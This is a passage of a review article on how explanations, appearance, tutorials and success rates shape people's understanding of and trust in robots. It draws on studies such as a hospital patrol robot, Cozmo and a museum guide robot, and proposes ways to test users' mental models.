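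The explanations also made people more likely to play doubles and high-scoring tiles early, as the robot did. Game results did not differ significantly between conditions, but wins are a poor measure of learning here. The opponents could study the robot's explanations too, so any improvement on both sides would partly cancel out. Unlike the Minecraft players, who lost time on any explanation they did not use at once, the domino players could apply what they learned to the next match.

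### Age, experience and role

Previous experience with robots made no significant difference to trust among the domino players, and neither did owning a pet, which the researchers thought might resemble working with a robot. Some of the groups they compared had fewer than ten people, so they could have missed a moderate difference. Judging by the Minecraft players, experience with the task seems to matter more than experience with robots.

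There is even less evidence on age. The Minecraft builders were all between 18 and 23. The NAO medicine task included people aged 19 to 66, but 30 participants are too few to compare age groups confidently. Results from students may not apply to older people who read small text more slowly or have trouble hearing a robot's voice.

A person's role determines what an explanation is for. An operator has to decide whether to step in, and the ship navigators gained situation awareness from fuller displays. A developer has to find the fault and can usually stop the robot to do so, which favours a full record of sensor readings and decisions. The West Point cadets' attempts to diagnose the scout robot suggest that a confidence figure alone would not be enough. A bystander may meet the robot only once, for a few seconds, so a rule that takes practice to interpret is of little use. *Leveraging generative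 AI for human understanding* (2025) argues for layered explanations, with a short version first and more detail on request. One system could then serve several roles, but people would still have to know when to ask for more.

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured what people did or understood with that format, even if it helped little or not at all.

| User and situation | Format | Evidence |
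|---|---|---|
| Less practised partner, task running | Short status phrase | Tested: faster building |
| Expert partner, task running | No running commentary | Tested: explanations slowed experts |
| Observer who has to predict the robot | Decision tree | Tested: better predictions |
| Partner in a task with breaks | Reasons during the breaks | Tested: changed strategy, no clear effect on wins |
| Person about to choose the wrong tool | "Do not do this, do that" | Tested: fewer errors, slower reactions |
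| Partner whose workload is rising | Fewer details as workload rises | Tested: more compliance, no better score |
| Partner who is falling behind | Shorter explanations | Only argued; longer ones lowered the score |
| Person with little attention to spare | Features grouped by similar value | Tested on maps; only argued for a working robot |
| Returning user | Only what is new to that user | Only argued |
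| Developer looking for a fault | Full record of readings and decisions | Only argued |
| Bystander | One sentence on what the robot will do next | Only argued |

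## What people come to believe about a robot over repeated use

Giving returning users only what is new to them makes sense if they have learned the rest correctly. Most experiments so far can't show whether people do learn it correctly, because each participant met the robot on a single day. People also start to form a mental model of a robot from its appearance, before it has done or said anything.

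### What people assume from a robot's looks

In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a single gripper arm, scores 10 out of 100 on a standard scale of human-likeness. NAO, the small humanoid from the domino games, scores 46, and Nadine, which looks much like a real woman, scores 97. Participants read descriptions of ten household actions, such as suggesting a nearby café, and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot.

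Most explanations implied that the robot could think, want, perceive, feel or choose (64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for NAO and 74% for Nadine). These figures probably overstate how far people credit robots with minds. For example, "The fridge was empty" counted because the robot must have perceived the fridge, but people might expect the same sentence from a smart fridge. The differences between the robots are more informative, although the correlation with human-likeness was weak (0.176) and only one robot represented each level.

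People expected the Toyota robot to mention scanning or sensors more often than the other two. The more human a robot looked, the less often they expected it to say that its user had told it to do something. A person who expects to hear that Nadine "saw creases in the fabric" may assume it would also notice a child's hand on the ironing board, but the robot may only have a program that detects folds. Kopecka and Such suggest that very human-like robots could use more machine-like explanations to correct such assumptions. They did not test this, and they asked people which explanations they expected, not which they would find useful.

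In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues argue that low expectations of a robot can persist because people who think it can do little seldom ask it for anything, so they never discover what it can do. People who expect a lot are more likely to see the robot fail, but people don't always act on what they see. In one experiment the paper cites, people carried out irreversible requests from a visibly faulty home robot even though they rated it as less reliable.

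### The first few minutes

Once a robot starts working, people can check their assumptions by watching it, but watching takes time from their own work. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, used this trade-off to measure trust. Sixty people played Snake, a computer game in which they steered a growing snake towards food while avoiding the walls and its own body. Meanwhile, a small toy robot, Cozmo, crossed a map of 36 squares on the table beside them. The players had to press a button whenever Cozmo entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet on it.

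Players could not pause the game, so each glance at the robot took their attention away from playing. Rosenthal and Carter counted key presses and lost games in the ten seconds before and after each moment when the robot could make an error. They treated faster and more successful play as a sign of neglect tolerance, which here means the player's willingness to leave the robot unwatched.

Each player saw three runs of about a minute, each on a different map. The robot made one error in each of two runs and none in the third. Half the players heard only which squares to report. The others also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid the comets", or the equivalent for the other maps.

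On the first two maps, players who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than those who had not. On the third map, the two groups played about equally well. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps while a robot is new, and that people without one soon learn the same thing by watching.

The pattern is statistically significant for key presses (p = 0.045) and lost games (p = 0.014), but the groups did not differ significantly on any single map. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the explanation may have stopped helping because players had become familiar with the robot or because something about the third map made the robot easier to follow.

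Players reported nearly all the robot's errors. Those who had heard the explanation played faster but reported errors just as quickly as the others, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain their speed. However, errors were easy to spot on the small, bright map.

The questionnaires after each run did not detect the effect of the explanation. Ratings of trust, reliability and dependability did fall when the robot made errors, although the paper's introduction states the opposite. Rosenthal and Carter infer that questionnaires are too coarse to detect small changes in trust. Alternatively, trust may not have changed. A player who knows that the robot steers around comets can guess where it will go next and needs fewer glances to follow it, even without trusting it more.

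### Five weeks with a patrol robot

Cozmo's rule was simple enough to learn in about two minutes. *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025) studied a more complicated robot for five weeks in a rehabilitation unit with mostly elderly patients. The robot patrolled the rooms day and night, covering more than 78 km, and looked for patients lying on the floor, patients standing up alone and closed doors that should have been open. When it found one, it sent an alert to the phones of all staff on duty, and whoever pressed "I handle it" went to the room. For some alerts, staff could also press a button marked "explain me more".

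The 31 participants, all nurses or nursing assistants, filled in a questionnaire before a hands-on tutorial, right after it, and then weekly. Because of holidays and shifts, only about 15 answered each time. Six multiple-choice questions tested objective understanding, for example by asking what the robot does after a closed-door alarm. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, so guessing among the five options would average 0.20. For subjective understanding, participants rated how sure they were of each answer from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

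Gebellí and colleagues also separated questions whose answers a person had had some way to learn from those whose answers they had not. Staff could see what the robot did after an alarm, but they could learn how it recognised a closed door only by requesting the relevant explanation, which was that it had found no free path into the room.

| | Felt, could learn | Felt, could not learn | Tested, could learn | Tested, could not learn |
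|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after the tutorial | 0.14 → 0.53 | 0.16 → 0.41 | 0.13 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.30 (n.s.) |
| Up to one week of work, and at least a month | 0.36 → 0.58 (n.s.) | 0.27 → 0.45 (n.s.) | 0.30 → 0.37 (n.s.) | 0.20 → 0.17 (n.s.) |
| Correlation with hours logged in to the robot's app | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.10 (n.s.) | −0.40 |

The tutorial taught people much of what it covered, but it also made them more confident about things it had not covered. Afterwards, people who had spent more hours logged in felt they understood the robot better. However, they did not score significantly higher on things they could have learned, and they scored lower on things they could not have learned.

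The tutorial results are more reliable than those for longer use because they compare the same 19 people before and after. The correlations come from 67 questionnaires from at most 31 people, but the analysis treats each questionnaire as a different person's, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Confident people may also have used the app more from the start. The comparison by weeks worked shows a similar pattern, but none of its differences is significant.

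The test had only six questions. As printed, two of them ask almost the same thing about what happens after someone presses "I handle it".

### Why a wrong idea can last

Gebellí and colleagues attribute the gap to limited feedback, which lets inaccurate mental models persist. For example, a nurse might believe that the robot recognises a closed door by its flat surface, one of the wrong answers in the test. That nurse gets the same alerts as a colleague who knows that the robot looks for a free path, and both usually find the door closed when they go to the room. Only an unusual case, such as an open door with a bed in the way, could reveal the mistake.

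This account could explain why scores fell with use. Someone with a plausible but wrong theory of how the robot works may never choose the right answer, and so would score worse than someone with no idea, who guesses right one time in five. Many participants who were moderately sure of an answer also said that they had guessed it. Over the weeks, participants increasingly attributed to "using the robot" what they had earlier attributed to the tutorial.

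The study did not vary how much feedback people got, so it can't show that more feedback would have helped. Staff with more hours did not score significantly better even on questions whose answers they could have learned, so access to the information was apparently not enough. Answering the same questions every week may by itself have made people feel surer. How the researchers sorted the questions could also have contributed to the fall. When someone requested an explanation, the researchers moved the related question to the group that person could learn about, which left the other group with the answers of people who had never asked.

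Giving explanations only on request has a weakness here, because a nurse who already feels sure of understanding the robot has no reason to press the button. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* keeps explanations optional in its design for a hospital patrol robot. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that a robot could give people feedback on how well they understand it, but expect some frustration if people suddenly discover that they understand it less well than they thought.

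People do seem to learn from a robot when they quickly find out whether they have understood it correctly. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (Hata, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2026), six blind or low-vision people walked through a museum with a guide robot in three weekly sessions. When the robot stopped, it said why, for instance "There are suitcases ahead." The user could then wait, act alone, or have the robot ask people to move or help.

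Users learned from the robot's movements whether it was still looking for a way round, information the message did not include. One said she "gradually came to understand that it was searching for a path" when it backed up and turned a little from side to side. If she waited and the robot moved on, she knew within seconds that she had been right.

Hata and colleagues conclude that users learned to step in only when the robot seemed stuck. One user acted on 5 of 7 alerts (71%) in the first week and 11 of 28 (39%) in the third. But the share rose for three of the six users, and crowds differed from week to week. The researchers did not check whether the robot would have got free without help, so the figures don't show how often users made the right choice.

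### What a tutorial adds

If use alone teaches people too little, a better introduction might help. *Teaming with a Robot in Mixed Reality* (Leichtmann, Meneweger and colleagues, 2024) compared two video tutorials for a mobile factory robot with an arm. The short tutorial (55 seconds) covered safety and technical details, such as the robot's speed. The long one (three and a half minutes) also covered the robot's signals and the gestures for calling it. Participants then worked with the real robot to clear rubbish from a sea floor projected around them.

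Among the 61 people in the analysis, trust rose after both tutorials and then stayed about the same during the games. People rated the long tutorial much more useful than the short one, but those who saw it did not trust the robot more, feel they understood it better or finish the games faster. Everyone saw a tutorial, so the rise in trust may have come partly from standing next to the robot for a while without anything going wrong.

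Interviews with 37 players suggest why the extra information helped so little. Even people who had seen the gestures on video didn't know how high to hold their hands, or whether the robot had missed a signal or was still processing it. They tried different movements and kept whatever seemed to work. Some wondered whether the lights at the robot's base meant it had recognised a gesture, but the lights only showed whether it was moving or standing still. Because the robot didn't confirm which gestures it had recognised, a player could easily think a gesture had caused something the robot would have done anyway.

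The content of a tutorial may matter more than its length. Leichtmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which two groups watched an introduction to a self-driving system that performed perfectly. One group also saw a scene about the system's limits. That group trusted the system less and behaved differently at the wheel, for instance in how they watched the road. Pagliarani and colleagues propose going further by letting people experience a robot's limits for themselves in their first sessions, before they use it unsupervised.

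### How people read a success rate

Teaching people a robot's limits is harder when its makers don't know all of them. Some new robots run on general-purpose learned models, which let people ask for almost any task in ordinary language, including tasks nobody has tested. Developers usually summarise how well such a model works as a success rate.

Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, tested how non-experts interpret robots' success rates. They analysed answers from 101 people who considered 16 kitchen tasks, such as putting a bottle of tea in the fridge door. For each task, people saw some combination of four pieces of information, or none: the robot's estimated success rate, how it expected to fail, its success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at that similar task. They judged whether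 the robot would succeed and then watched a video of one attempt. The "estimates" were real test results presented as predictions, so they were more accurate than a robot's own forecasts might be.

People were more comfortable with the robot when the success rate was higher. Of the four facts, only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions of whether the robot would succeed, which were then right 61.9% of the time. Predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate, since the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. Predicting success only when the rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time. The researchers inferred predictions from how confident people said they were and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, which may understate people's accuracy.

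A robot's success rate on one task can be a badly misleading guide to its success on a similar one. One model put a can of soup in the fridge in four of five attempts, but a bottle of tea in only one of five. Three lab members had independently chosen the most similar task for each of the 16 tasks, and the soup was the match for the tea. With only five attempts at each, though, the difference could be chance, because four successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

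Larger samples don't solve the problem if failures cluster in one kind of task. For example, a hypothetical kitchen robot tries to put away 100 items and succeeds with 90.

| | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cans and boxes | 80 | 78 | 97.5% |
| Glasses | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All items | 100 | 90 | 90% |

An owner who knows only the 90% figure and asks the robot to put away 30 glasses after a party would expect three failures, but 12 are likely. The owner may also waste time watching the robot handle cans. A software update that made the robot perfect with cans but slightly worse with glasses, at 11 successes in 20, would raise the overall success rate to 91%.

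The owner may use the robot for some time before correcting their mistake. An owner who starts with cans has about an even chance of seeing the robot put 27 of them in the cupboard without a failure. By then, the owner may think the robot is safe with anything.

A description of typical failures would help people judge how much damage a failure could do, which a success rate doesn't indicate. Most of Sheidlower and colleagues' participants rated such descriptions as useful, although the descriptions did not significantly improve predictions of success. Someone who knows that a robot tends to drop things can also stand ready to catch them. In a smaller study, 14 people watched a real robot arm put cans of soup on a shelf, and one worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor.

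A robot can also change while people are still learning what to expect from it. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's software may improve while its owner still judges it by the first session. Its parts may also wear out while the owner grows more confident in it after months without trouble.

### What would count as a fair test

How much people like a robot is a poor guide to how well they understand it. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) describes a companion robot that communicates without words. Older people who met it without its display read its signals less accurately than those who met the full version, and found it much harder to understand (a difference of 1.18 standard deviations). But they accepted it almost as readily (a difference of 0.31 standard deviations).

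A fair test would have people use their mental model, and there are at least three ways to do this.

| Task | Who used it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the robot's next action | Edmonds and colleagues with medicine bottles, Paleja and colleagues with observers in Minecraft, and Gebellí and colleagues in some questions | Whether the action will succeed |
| Name the conditions in which it will fail | Nobody in full. The West Point cadets named faulty parts, and Das and colleagues' participants diagnosed failures that had already happened | Whether people notice those conditions while busy |
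| Choose when to rely on it or step in | Wang and colleagues with the scout robot, and Mangalindan and colleagues with hospital deliveries | Why people chose as they did |

Choosing when to step in comes closest to what users need, but scoring it requires a record of when stepping in was right. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows how to do this, though with translation software instead of a robot. Users could request a new translation, which was worth doing only if the first one contained an error that mattered. The researchers subtracted each user's points from the maximum possible, and this gap shrank as users answered more questions. The same score would work for Hata and colleagues' museum robot if an observer recorded which stops the robot could have resolved alone.

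Testing whether people can name the conditions under which a robot fails requires cases where a plausible but wrong theory gives a different answer from the correct one. For the patrol robot, a tester could describe an open door with a bed across it and ask whether the robot would report a closed door. Das and colleagues chose failures that they expected people to understand, such as an object being too far away. A robot run by a general-purpose learned model may fail for reasons that can't be described so simply, so a tester would have to use a range of cases and compare people's predictions with what the robot does.

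The test should also measure confidence on the same scale as knowledge. Gebellí and colleagues warn against comparing their two scores directly, because a confidence of 0.5 on their scale does not mean that someone expects to get half the answers right. They could instead ask people how many of the six questions they think they answered correctly. A nurse who expects five correct answers and gets two has overestimated by three. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend reporting overestimates and underestimates separately. If half the staff overestimated by three and the other half underestimated by three, the average error would be zero, even though everyone had misjudged how well they understood the robot. They also recommend reporting how often people step in and repeating the measurements over time.
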